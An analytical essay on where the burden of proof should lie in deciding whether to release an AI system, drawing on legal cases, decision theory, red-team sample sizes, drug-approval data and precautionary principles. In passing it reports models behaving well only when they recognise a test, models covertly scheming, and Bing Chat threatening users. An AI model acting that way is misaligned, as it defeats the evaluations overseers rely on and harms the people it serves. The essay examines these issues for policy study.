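# Who should bear the burden of proof that an AI deployment's benefits exceed its risks

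## What a burden of proof is and where it enters a deployment decision

A burden of proof is the duty to convince whoever is making a decision, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The idea comes from the courts, but it applies wherever somebody has to decide on incomplete evidence. Releasing an AI system is usually such a decision, because the system will probably do some good and may do some harm, and testing before release only partly shows whether the good outweighs the harm. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system stays off the market when the developer carries the burden and is released when a regulator carries it.

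Governments and researchers disagree about where the burden belongs. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argues that anyone who releases an AI system should have to prove that it works as its maker claims. In the same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt far-reaching policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can make evidence harder to get, because it postpones rules that would uncover that evidence.

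### Four questions inside one phrase

People use "burden of proof" to refer to who has to supply the evidence, who has to make a convincing case, how convincing the evidence has to be, and what happens if nobody succeeds. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide a dispute when the evidence is close, as happened in the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his Maryland school district offered him a place at either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes, so they sent him to a private school and sought the fees at a hearing. The hearing judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district carried the burden, the same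 judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden on whichever side asks for the hearing, in line with the ordinary American rule that the person who wants to change the present state of affairs has to justify the change.

Supplying evidence is a separate duty, the burden of production. Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for both duties, but American courts eventually settled on it for the duty to convince, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The case concerned the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker who claimed disability benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had won a black lung claim with the rule's help. The Court rejected the rule because the US Administrative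 Procedure Act puts the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. On that reading, the burden in a formal hearing would fall on an agency seeking an order against an AI model, or on a company seeking a licence for one.

One party may have to produce evidence while another has to convince. An American evidence textbook, in *§ 4.05 Key Points*, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions, the accused must first produce evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. An AI law could likewise require a developer to hand over its test results but leave the regulator to convince a court that the model is too dangerous.

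The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In a civil trial over an unpaid debt, the plaintiff has to show only that the debt more likely than not exists, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to show guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which standard applied in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, while conceding that the proof might not remove reasonable doubt, and had sent him to a training school for what could have been six years. The Court reversed because a child who faces confinement for a crime is entitled to the criminal standard. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for fraud, deportation and committing someone to a mental hospital.

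The default is what happens to the deployment if nobody proves anything. In a trial, the accused goes free or the money stays where it is. With AI, the default depends on the rules in place. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts current AI practice, in which a deployment counts as valid until something goes wrong, with the aviation software-tool standard DO-330, under which approval lapses unless someone shows that it still holds.

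A default can also apply before a dispute is resolved. During a dispute like the Schaffers', federal law keeps the child in the current school, whoever has the burden of proof. Similarly, a regulator might be able to hold a model back during a review even though the regulator must eventually prove the danger, or a developer might keep a model running through years of appeals. Developers now replace their models every few months, so the interim default may matter more than the final ruling.

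### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides cases on incomplete evidence will get some wrong. In a concurring opinion in the *Winship* case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a factfinder can only reach a belief about what probably happened, and that a mistaken belief can either convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. Holding the prosecution to a stricter standard of proof means fewer mistaken convictions but more mistaken acquittals.

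The equivalents for AI are wrongful approval, which is releasing a system that does more harm than good, and wrongful refusal, which is blocking or delaying a system that would have done more good than harm. An employer makes the first mistake by installing a hiring tool that screens out good applicants because of a disability. A health regulator makes the second by rejecting software that would have found tumours that radiologists miss. Any rule about the burden of proof accepts more of one mistake to get fewer of the other, and how many more it accepts depends on how harmful each mistake is.

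### What is up for decision

"Deployment" covers several decisions, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for the next.

A developer's own staff usually get a model first. This internal use carries risk but also produces evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. A developer may next give limited access to chosen customers or outside testers, and then release the model generally through an app or a programming interface. At both stages the developer still runs the model on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse, add filters, or withdraw the model. But if the developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone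 can download them, run a private copy, and strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot recall those copies, so a wrongful approval at that stage is permanent.

Safeguards change with the stage of deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A safety claim that relies on such safeguards holds only where they are present. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about a Google DeepMind argument that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, could not lead to severe harm. The argument covered use inside Google, but a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight and has to build and justify controls from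 scratch. So the claim to be proved is always about a particular deployment, since "this model is safe" is too vague to prove or disprove.

### Who decides, and what they can see

For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, the developer usually decides first. It picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are enough. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it lets the developer judge its own conduct. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Still, the developer has more evidence than anyone else. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments and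 adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limits. One limit is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

An auditor sees what the developer agrees to show. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for the scope of their work, conflicts of interest and publication. These groups have far more access than the public does, but on terms that OpenAI wrote.

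A regulator sees what the law entitles it to and what companies volunteer, and companies have reasons to volunteer little. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A court can compel documents, but normally only after someone claims an injury, and it hears one dispute at a time.

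It seems unfair to make a party prove facts that only its opponent knows. The Schaffers argued this, and the U.S. Supreme Court called it their most plausible argument but rejected it because parents already had the right to see school records and to obtain an independent evaluation of their child. By the same reasoning, the case for making AI developers carry the burden of proof is strong when regulators and injured people can't see the developers' files, and weaker when developers have to open them.

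For everyday products, different people make the decision, and the burden of proof is often different too. An American employer can generally start using a hiring tool without anyone's permission. A rejected applicant who suspects deliberate discrimination has to sue and carries the burden of proof throughout, while the employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason. The maker of diagnostic software generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before the software reaches American hospitals, so doubt counts against the maker. Self-driving cars are subject to both approaches. California requires a company to get a permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads, while federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and requires the regulator to show a defect later.

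The organisation that buys the system also has to make a decision. A hospital has to answer to a patient, a bank to a regulator and a ministry to a parliament. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that these organisations cannot defend their AI decisions today because nobody can show who checked the system. They depend on evidence that the developer holds.

NTIA thought it impractical to certify every AI system before release, because so many products will contain AI. Several organisations that sent it comments, including OpenAI, supported government licensing for the most capable models. Others warned that licences would protect large companies from new competitors.

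### One file, two outcomes

Suppose we have the following evidence about a new general-purpose model. In a hospital trial, doctors who used the model finished their notes an hour earlier each day. Programmers worked faster with it but let more security flaws through. On four tests of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, it scored below the developer's danger threshold three times and above it once. Outside testers got past its filters twice in 400 attempts. The developer patched both holes, but nobody has tested the patches.

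Suppose an official reviews the evidence and concludes that releasing a model is equally likely to do more good than harm or more harm than good. The official must refuse the release if the developer has to show that good is more likely, but must allow it if the regulator has to show that harm is more likely, even though the official's beliefs are the same in both cases.

Exact ties are rare, as the Justices pointed out in the Schaffer case, but the burden of proof decides more cases when the standard of proof is higher. In the table below, "clear and convincing" means at least 75% confidence, a figure chosen only for illustration because courts attach no number to the phrase.

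| Official's estimate that release does more good than harm | Developer must show good is more likely than not | Developer must show good by clear and convincing evidence | Regulator must show harm is more likely than not | Regulator must show harm by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| 50% | Refuse | Refuse | Release | Release |
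| 70% | Release | Refuse | Release | Release |
| 90% | Release | Release | Release | Release |

Under "more likely than not", moving the burden changes the result only if the official puts the chance that benefits exceed risks at exactly 50%. Under "clear and convincing", it changes the result for any estimate between 25% and 75%, and evidence as mixed as this tends to produce an estimate in that range. The burden of production matters too. If the developer could lawfully leave out the one bad biology test, the official's estimate might rise from 50% to 70%, and a developer who had to meet the "more likely than not" standard would then win.

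According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5-Thinking or ChatGPT-Agent had reached dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic lacked such evidence for Claude Opus 4 but said it could not rule this out. Both companies treated the uncertainty as a reason to add extra safeguards, but it did not stop them from releasing the models.

Later sections discuss three approaches to such a file. A precautionary principle permits or requires protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of an action in one unit, usually money, and compares the action with the alternatives. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

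### Why "prove it is safe" cannot mean mathematical proof

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from exact premises. Engineers can sometimes prove facts about software this way, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. But whether a release will do more good than harm depends on millions of users, attackers who adapt, and tools that nobody has written yet. No one can state all of that as exact premises known to be true.

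Testing cannot eliminate uncertainty about a deployment's risks. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a true failure rate of about one in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of trials). At a million uses a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

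Courts have faced this difficulty in predicting what people will do. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong a state's proof must be that someone is mentally ill and dangerous before it can confine them to a hospital indefinitely. The Justices doubted that psychiatrists could prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, so they settled on clear and convincing evidence. They observed that even the criminal standard is a compromise between protecting the individual and what can be proved. Forecasting what an AI system will do looks much more like forecasting whether a patient is dangerous than like finding out who committed a theft.

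If a standard of proof is impossible to meet, requiring the developer to meet it bans deployment, while requiring the regulator to meet it lets any deployment go ahead. Casper and colleagues see the second danger in the 2024 debate over a California AI bill, when Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. A regulator who had to wait for such evidence could not prevent the first disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful without past data to calibrate them, and that governments should not act on them. They may be right about the estimates, but missing data makes a new system's benefits uncertain as well as its risks, so a further argument is needed to show that the regulator should bear the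 burden of proof.

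## How the costs of the two possible mistakes set the standard of proof

When there is too little data to be sure of a release's benefits or risks, an official can still ask how much harm would come from wrongly allowing it and how much from wrongly blocking it. The official can then use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to turn those two estimates into a standard of proof.

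### The break-even probability

Suppose a system is either acceptable or dangerous, and the official doesn't know which. Releasing an acceptable system gains B, compared with holding it back. Releasing a dangerous one loses L. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, release gains (1 − p)B on average and loses pL, so it is worthwhile only if

pL < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(B + L).

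B is the cost of a wrongful refusal and L is the cost of a wrongful approval. Their ratio sets the limit on how likely the system can be to be unacceptable and still be approved. If B and L are equal, the limit is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard. If L is three times B, the limit is 25%, so the official must be at least 75% confident that the system is acceptable. If L is 99 times B, the limit is 1%. Someone has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but nobody has to put a dollar figure on either.

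*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for an AI system that decides whether a donated kidney stays in the normal order of offers or leaves it. If wrongly taking a kidney out of the order is half as bad as wrongly leaving it in, the system should leave it in only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

The limit also determines who carries the burden of proof. Inconclusive evidence leaves the official with roughly the same probability of harm they started with. If that probability is above the limit, the system stays off the market until someone produces evidence of safety, so the developer carries the burden. If it is below the limit, the regulator carries it. With a limit of 1%, the developer carries the burden even for a system that everyone thinks is 95% likely to be safe.

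### How much evidence it takes

In that last case, the probability of danger starts at 5% and must fall to the limit of 1%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of danger start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and must fall to 1 to 99. Evidence that is k times more likely if the system is acceptable than if it is dangerous divides those odds by k. The developer therefore needs evidence for which k is 99/19, or about 5.2.

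Suppose the evidence is that the system passed a test which every acceptable system passes. The test is strong enough only if dangerous systems pass it less than about 19% of the time. If dangerous systems pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 2.6%, and the official still has to refuse. Passing three such tests would lower it to 0.65% if a dangerous system's results on them are independent, which they may not be. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calculates that a long run of clean tests could cut the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000, but the calculation fails if the system behaves well only when it recognises a test.

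A report that a model passed a test means little unless the official knows how often an unsafe model would also pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many prompts are needed in red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur assumes that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the official initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. An acceptable model here produces harmful output half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to justify release. If the rate is 0.01%, 92,097 are needed. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, and many suites contain reworded versions of the same prompt, which provide less information than the same number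 of independent prompts.

Skilled attackers can supply stronger evidence with far less effort. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe, which would be enough for our 5% case. But if the campaign still breaks 90% of unsafe models and instead breaks 85% of acceptable ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and the developer would need five independent failures. The success rate against unsafe models therefore can't show on its own how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is acceptable. To measure that rate, testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

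### Refuse, wait or approve

The official's test so far has given only a pass or a fail, but most evidence is more like a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is too high. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cutoff when the scores of two groups overlap. Dangerous systems score higher on average than acceptable ones, but some acceptable systems score high and some dangerous ones score low. The best cutoff depends on the costs of the two mistakes, the starting probability that a system is dangerous, and the distance between the two groups' average scores.

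The table below applies Kaivanto's formula to the running example, with a 5% starting probability and L equal to 99 times B. The gap is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Gap between dangerous and acceptable systems | Acceptable systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 83% | 2.0% |

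With the weakest test, the official should refuse practically everything, whatever the score. Kaivanto identifies this refuse zone with a moderate version of the precautionary principle. If wrongful refusal were the far costlier mistake, the official should approve practically everything, which Kaivanto identifies with a moderate version of the "innovation principle", an industry-backed demand that regulators count the losses from blocking new products. In the zone between the two, which Kaivanto labels "wait-and-monitor", the decision depends on the score. On this account the two principles are compatible, because each is right for a different ratio of costs. They conflict only when someone treats one of the costs as infinite.

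The middle zone gets wider as tests improve. If tests can't tell the groups apart at all, the zone disappears, and the slightest imbalance in expected costs produces a flat refusal or a flat approval. Kaivanto suggests that this is one source of polarisation, because people who don't trust the science end up demanding opposite things even when they differ only modestly about the costs. Developers who carry the burden of proof also have a reason to want better tests, since moving from a gap of 1 to a gap of 3 in the table raises an acceptable system's chance of approval from 12% to 83%.

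The label "wait-and-monitor" implies an option that Kaivanto's basic model doesn't include, though. The model has only two actions, approving and refusing, so the official acts on today's score even in the middle zone. Deciding whether to wait for a better score requires a separate calculation.

### What waiting is worth

In the running example, immediate release would lose 4B on average (0.95 × B − 0.05 × 99B), so refusing is better. Suppose a further test would pass every acceptable system and catch 90% of dangerous ones. An official who waits for the result and releases the system only if it passes can expect to gain about 0.46B. Waiting is worthwhile if the test and the delay together cost less than that. A test that dangerous systems pass half the time would be worth nothing here, because the official would refuse even after a pass.

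Waiting can also be worthwhile when the default is release. If the starting probability of danger were 0.5%, the official would be right to approve without more evidence, but the better test would still be worth about 0.45B. So parties that don't carry the burden of proof should sometimes pay for evidence too.

These calculations need a starting probability. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) does without one by minimising the worst-case shortfall against a decision-maker who already knew the truth. An official can accept a policy, reject it or collect more data, and the paper calculates the most that official should pay for the data. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each, the median break-even price was about $3,500 but the mean was $310,000. A $500,000 follow-up study was worthwhile for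 only three programmes. If AI systems are similar, only a few would need a long and very expensive wait for more evidence.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out the benefits that people lose during the delay, which is reasonable if the delay is short compared with the policy's life. For an AI model that developers will replace within months, a three-month study could use up much of the model's useful life. But B is only the new model's advantage over whatever people would use in the meantime, so they lose little by waiting if the previous model already provides most of the benefit.

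Waiting matters most when a release is irreversible. A refusal delays the benefits, but an official can reverse that decision next month, whereas no one can recall published model weights. Kaivanto draws here on a 1974 analysis by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to develop a wilderness when people might later understand its value better. Developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. An official deciding on an irreversible release should count the same kind of loss, which makes L larger in the B/(B + L) rule.

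If the developer can withdraw the system, L includes only the harm done before the withdrawal. Say that this reduces L from 99B to 9B. The limit rises from 1% to 10%, and our 5% system now qualifies without any further evidence. The same model, with the same test results, could be fit for release through the developer's own servers and unfit for release as downloadable weights. (A refusal can do permanent harm as well, of course, if patients die while the software that would have helped them is under review. That belongs in B.)

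### Sandboxes and staged release

Kaivanto proposes using regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product on a limited scale and for a limited time while the regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term in 2016 with a scheme for financial products, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. One of them, the British medicines regulator's AI Airlock, covers AI medical software intended for the National Health Service.

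Small scale alone doesn't justify a trial that would fail the rule at full scale. If a trial reaches 1% of the eventual users, B and L may both shrink a hundredfold, which would leave the limit unchanged. A sandbox helps if the regulator can stop the trial before much harm accumulates, because that reduces L by more than B. It also helps by producing evidence for the next decision. Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few customers and adds more as results come in, works for the same two reasons.

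Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models. These models have open-ended uses, and some users will be careless or malicious, so nobody can list all the costs of a mistaken approval. This is a fair objection, but it applies to the whole approach, because there is no reliable L without a list of costs. Staged release can still limit the damage if harm grows gradually with the number of users, but it offers much less protection if one early customer could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

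### What the rule would change in drug trials

Drug approval, where developers must generally prove their case before sale, gives the fullest worked example of the rule with real data. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would do patients the least expected harm. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the convention, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, where the convention is therefore too lax.

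Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper with the same title, set out the method for 25 deadly diseases. Wrongful approval exposes patients to the side effects of an ineffective drug, which they scored at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Wrongful refusal leaves the disease as it is, so they scored its harm as the severity of the disease, estimated from American data on deaths and disability. They also counted the harm to people who receive an ineffective drug during the trial and to everyone else who has to wait for an effective one. The last column of the table applies the B/(B + L) rule to their severity scores.

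| Disease | Severity | Best tolerance for a useless drug passing | Approve if the probability that the drug is useless is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.15 | 4.1% | 68% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

The second-to-last column, the tolerance, is how often a useless drug gets through the trial. The last column is how doubtful the official may be about a particular drug after seeing its results and still approve it. For pancreatic cancer the official may be very doubtful, because a patient with no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work.

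Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise a regulator as too strict or too lax without specifying how bad the disease is. The same goes for AI, where a single standard of proof for every system would probably be too strict for software that detects an untreatable cancer early and too lax for a slightly better shopping assistant. The drug figures don't carry over directly, however, because they use one average score for the side effects of every drug and so don't account for rare disasters. Also, most people harmed by a bad drug are patients who hoped to gain from it, while a dangerous AI release may hurt people who never used the system.

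Regulators have begun to take the approach seriously. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) keeps 2.5% as the usual tolerance for false positives in conventional trials. For trials that use Bayes' rule, it also allows criteria that minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or refusing an effective one.

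### Arguing over the inputs

This works only if people can agree on B, L and the starting probability. For drugs, there are at least statistics on deaths and disability. For a new AI model, there may be no comparable data, and the dispute about who carries the burden then becomes a dispute about these numbers.

With a starting probability of 5%, the developer carries the burden if L is more than 19 times B, and the regulator carries it if L is less. A company that puts L at 10 times B and a critic who puts it at 1,000 times B therefore disagree about who carries the burden of proof, even if neither mentions it. The starting probability matters just as much. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the initial chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the optimal chance of approving a useless drug rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. In Kaur's example, starting at 5% instead of 50% would reduce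 the number of clean prompts an official needs from 915 to about 330.

One sensible response is to try a range of values, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends for deployment decisions where the costs or the share of bad cases are uncertain. Sometimes this settles who carries the burden. If everyone puts the starting probability between 1% and 10%, and L at 200 to 1,000 times B, the limit is at most 0.5% and the developer carries the burden on any of these views. But if some people think L could be as low as 20 times B, the limit could be as high as 4.8%, and the answer depends on whose numbers the official uses. The official then needs a rule for which numbers to use when the disagreement can't be resolved, and that rule is another burden of proof.

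The starting probability also depends on the standard itself, because the standard affects who applies. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a company can pay $10 million for a trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company won't test a drug it knows to be useless, because the expected return is only $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million, and companies will submit many useless drugs. Reducing the chance of passing to 0.5% deters them again. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) analyses how a regulator should set its threshold when applicants respond to these incentives, and checks its model against drug-approval data. This deterrence is likely to be weaker for frontier AI. By the time a developer seeks approval, it has already paid for training,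 and further testing is cheap compared with the revenue from a release, so even a developer with private doubts has good reason to apply.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, reach a conclusion more favourable to developers. They model a company that gathers evidence to persuade an evaluator, and find that when evidence is expensive enough, society does best to let the company decide. But their measure of social welfare is the sum of the company's and the evaluator's payoffs, so it counts harm to outsiders only as far as the evaluator takes it into account. Much of the debate about AI is about that harm.

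The developer holds much of the evidence for these inputs and gains from optimistic figures. In its draft, FDA tells drug companies to state their starting probabilities in advance and justify them. An AI law could require developers to do the same for all three inputs. Developers would then have a burden of production, regardless of who had the burden of proof.

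## What the precautionary principle asks and of whom

Precautionary principles are rules for officials who have to make a decision even though people can't agree on how bad the two mistakes would be or how likely a system is to be dangerous. The weakest version only stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while the strongest requires anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe. People who argue about "the precautionary principle" in AI often have different versions in mind.

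### Three versions, from weak to strong

| Version | What triggers it | What it then requires | Who must supply evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Governments may not cite uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection | Nobody in particular |
| European Commission's Communication (2000) | A preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, after a look at costs and benefits, with later review | Officials first, then whoever the measure names |
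| Wingspread Statement (1998) | A threat of harm to human health or the environment | Precautionary measures, after an open process that considers the alternatives | The proponent of the activity |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" protective measures. The principle leaves the burden of proof where it was. If governments applied it to AI, a regulator would still have to make a case for restricting a model, but the developer couldn't defeat that case merely by pointing out that the science was unsettled. Members of Congress made roughly that objection to California's AI bill in 2024.

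The European Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle is guidance for regulators. Officials may act once they have reasonable grounds for concern, but they must treat similar products alike and revise their measures as data come in. They can also specify who must produce those data. The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. European law already treats some products, such as drugs and pesticides, as dangerous until the manufacturer shows otherwise. For other products, a regulator can put the burden on the producer in a particular case, but the Commission wrote that "this cannot be made a general rule".

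The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of academics and environmentalists in Wisconsin. Its trigger is easy to meet because the harm need not be serious or irreversible. Its second sentence puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, quotes only the first sentence in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He then describes the principle as requiring innovators to prove that their technologies "will not cause any theoretical harms", which is a much harsher rule. The statement sets no standard of proof, so a developer could in principle meet its requirement by showing that a system is more likely safe than not.

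### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds the weak versions sensible but nearly empty. He argues that the strong version forbids every option, including precaution, because it treats a threat of harm as enough to forbid an activity, and precautions can cause harm too. Strict screening of new drugs protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power prevents meltdowns but may lead a country to burn more coal.

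The same thing happens with software that reads scans. Releasing it might harm patients whose tumours it misses, but withholding it might harm others whose tumours it would have found and the radiologist doesn't. The developer can't prove that release threatens nobody, nor can the regulator prove that of refusal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to notice new and vivid risks, and to mind a loss more than a missed gain.

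A defender could make the principle usable by arguing that it applies only to new activities and that refusing permission doesn't count as a new activity. But that means ignoring any harm the status quo causes. The Wingspread participants evidently didn't want that, since they asked decision-makers to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

### Which replies work

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where it makes sense to prepare for the worst. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes purely invented threats. When all these conditions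 hold, the decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

This answers Sunstein. The rule applies only where the cautious option guarantees a tolerable outcome, so caution can't be as bad as what it prevents. But the rule covers few AI products. Hospitals care a great deal about finding more tumours, so diagnostic software doesn't meet the second condition, and most other useful systems wouldn't either.

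Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), covers more cases. Steel requires a precaution to pass two tests of proportionality. The version of the principle that recommends the precaution must not also recommend against it, and among the precautions that pass, the less burdensome one is better. For example, the rule "prevent anything that could realistically kill thousands of people" can justify holding back a model that might help someone make a pathogen, if the delay would only make programmers work more slowly. If the same model was also speeding up work on a vaccine during a pandemic, the rule would count against the delay too, and the delay would fail the first test. The official would then need a more precise rule, perhaps one that considers how likely each set of deaths is.

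Sunstein also proposes a repair, an "anti-catastrophe" principle. Under it, regulators should guard against the worst case when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. They should also consider the precaution's costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. In practice, this is close to what Gardiner and Steel propose.

Nassim Taleb and four coauthors take a harder line in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They are concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will eventually be wiped out even at favourable odds, so the average return is no guide to whether the bets are safe. If each release of a new model had an independent 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after n releases would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% after 100 releases and 63% after 1,000. An official who judged each release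 separately might approve them all because each risk looked small. Taleb and his coauthors therefore want proponents of any action with a suspected risk of severe global harm to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops but exempt nuclear power, because they think the damage from an accident would be local.

The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason to set a limit for a whole series of releases, but it assumes that the risk per release stays the same. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 0.1%, the total would never reach 0.2%. The rule based on this arithmetic is weaker. It sets a very low bar for the critic ("suspected") and a very high one for the developer (near-certainty), and it doesn't settle cases where refusal could also end in ruin. In the B/(B + L) formula, an infinite L reduces the tolerable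 probability of danger to zero, but the formula is undefined if B is also infinite. The official then has to estimate probabilities after all, to judge which choice makes ruin less likely.

Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version of the precautionary principle as a general rule, but not Gardiner's and Steel's narrower versions. Both give officials a coherent way to be cautious, and Steel's works for more decisions. Both also split the burden of proof. The critic or regulator first has the burden of production, which means showing that the threat is realistic, and the developer then has the burden of persuasion. Some courts split the burden of proof on self-defence in the same way.

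### Treating both mistakes alike

Another response is to drop the presumption of harm. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and Pesticide B shows no sign of it. An official who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise must treat them as equally dangerous and spend as much on controlling B as A. Tomasik would give A a 0.9 chance of being carcinogenic and B a 0.4 chance, and act on those numbers. The figures are rough, but assigning both pesticides a probability of 1 is more arbitrary.

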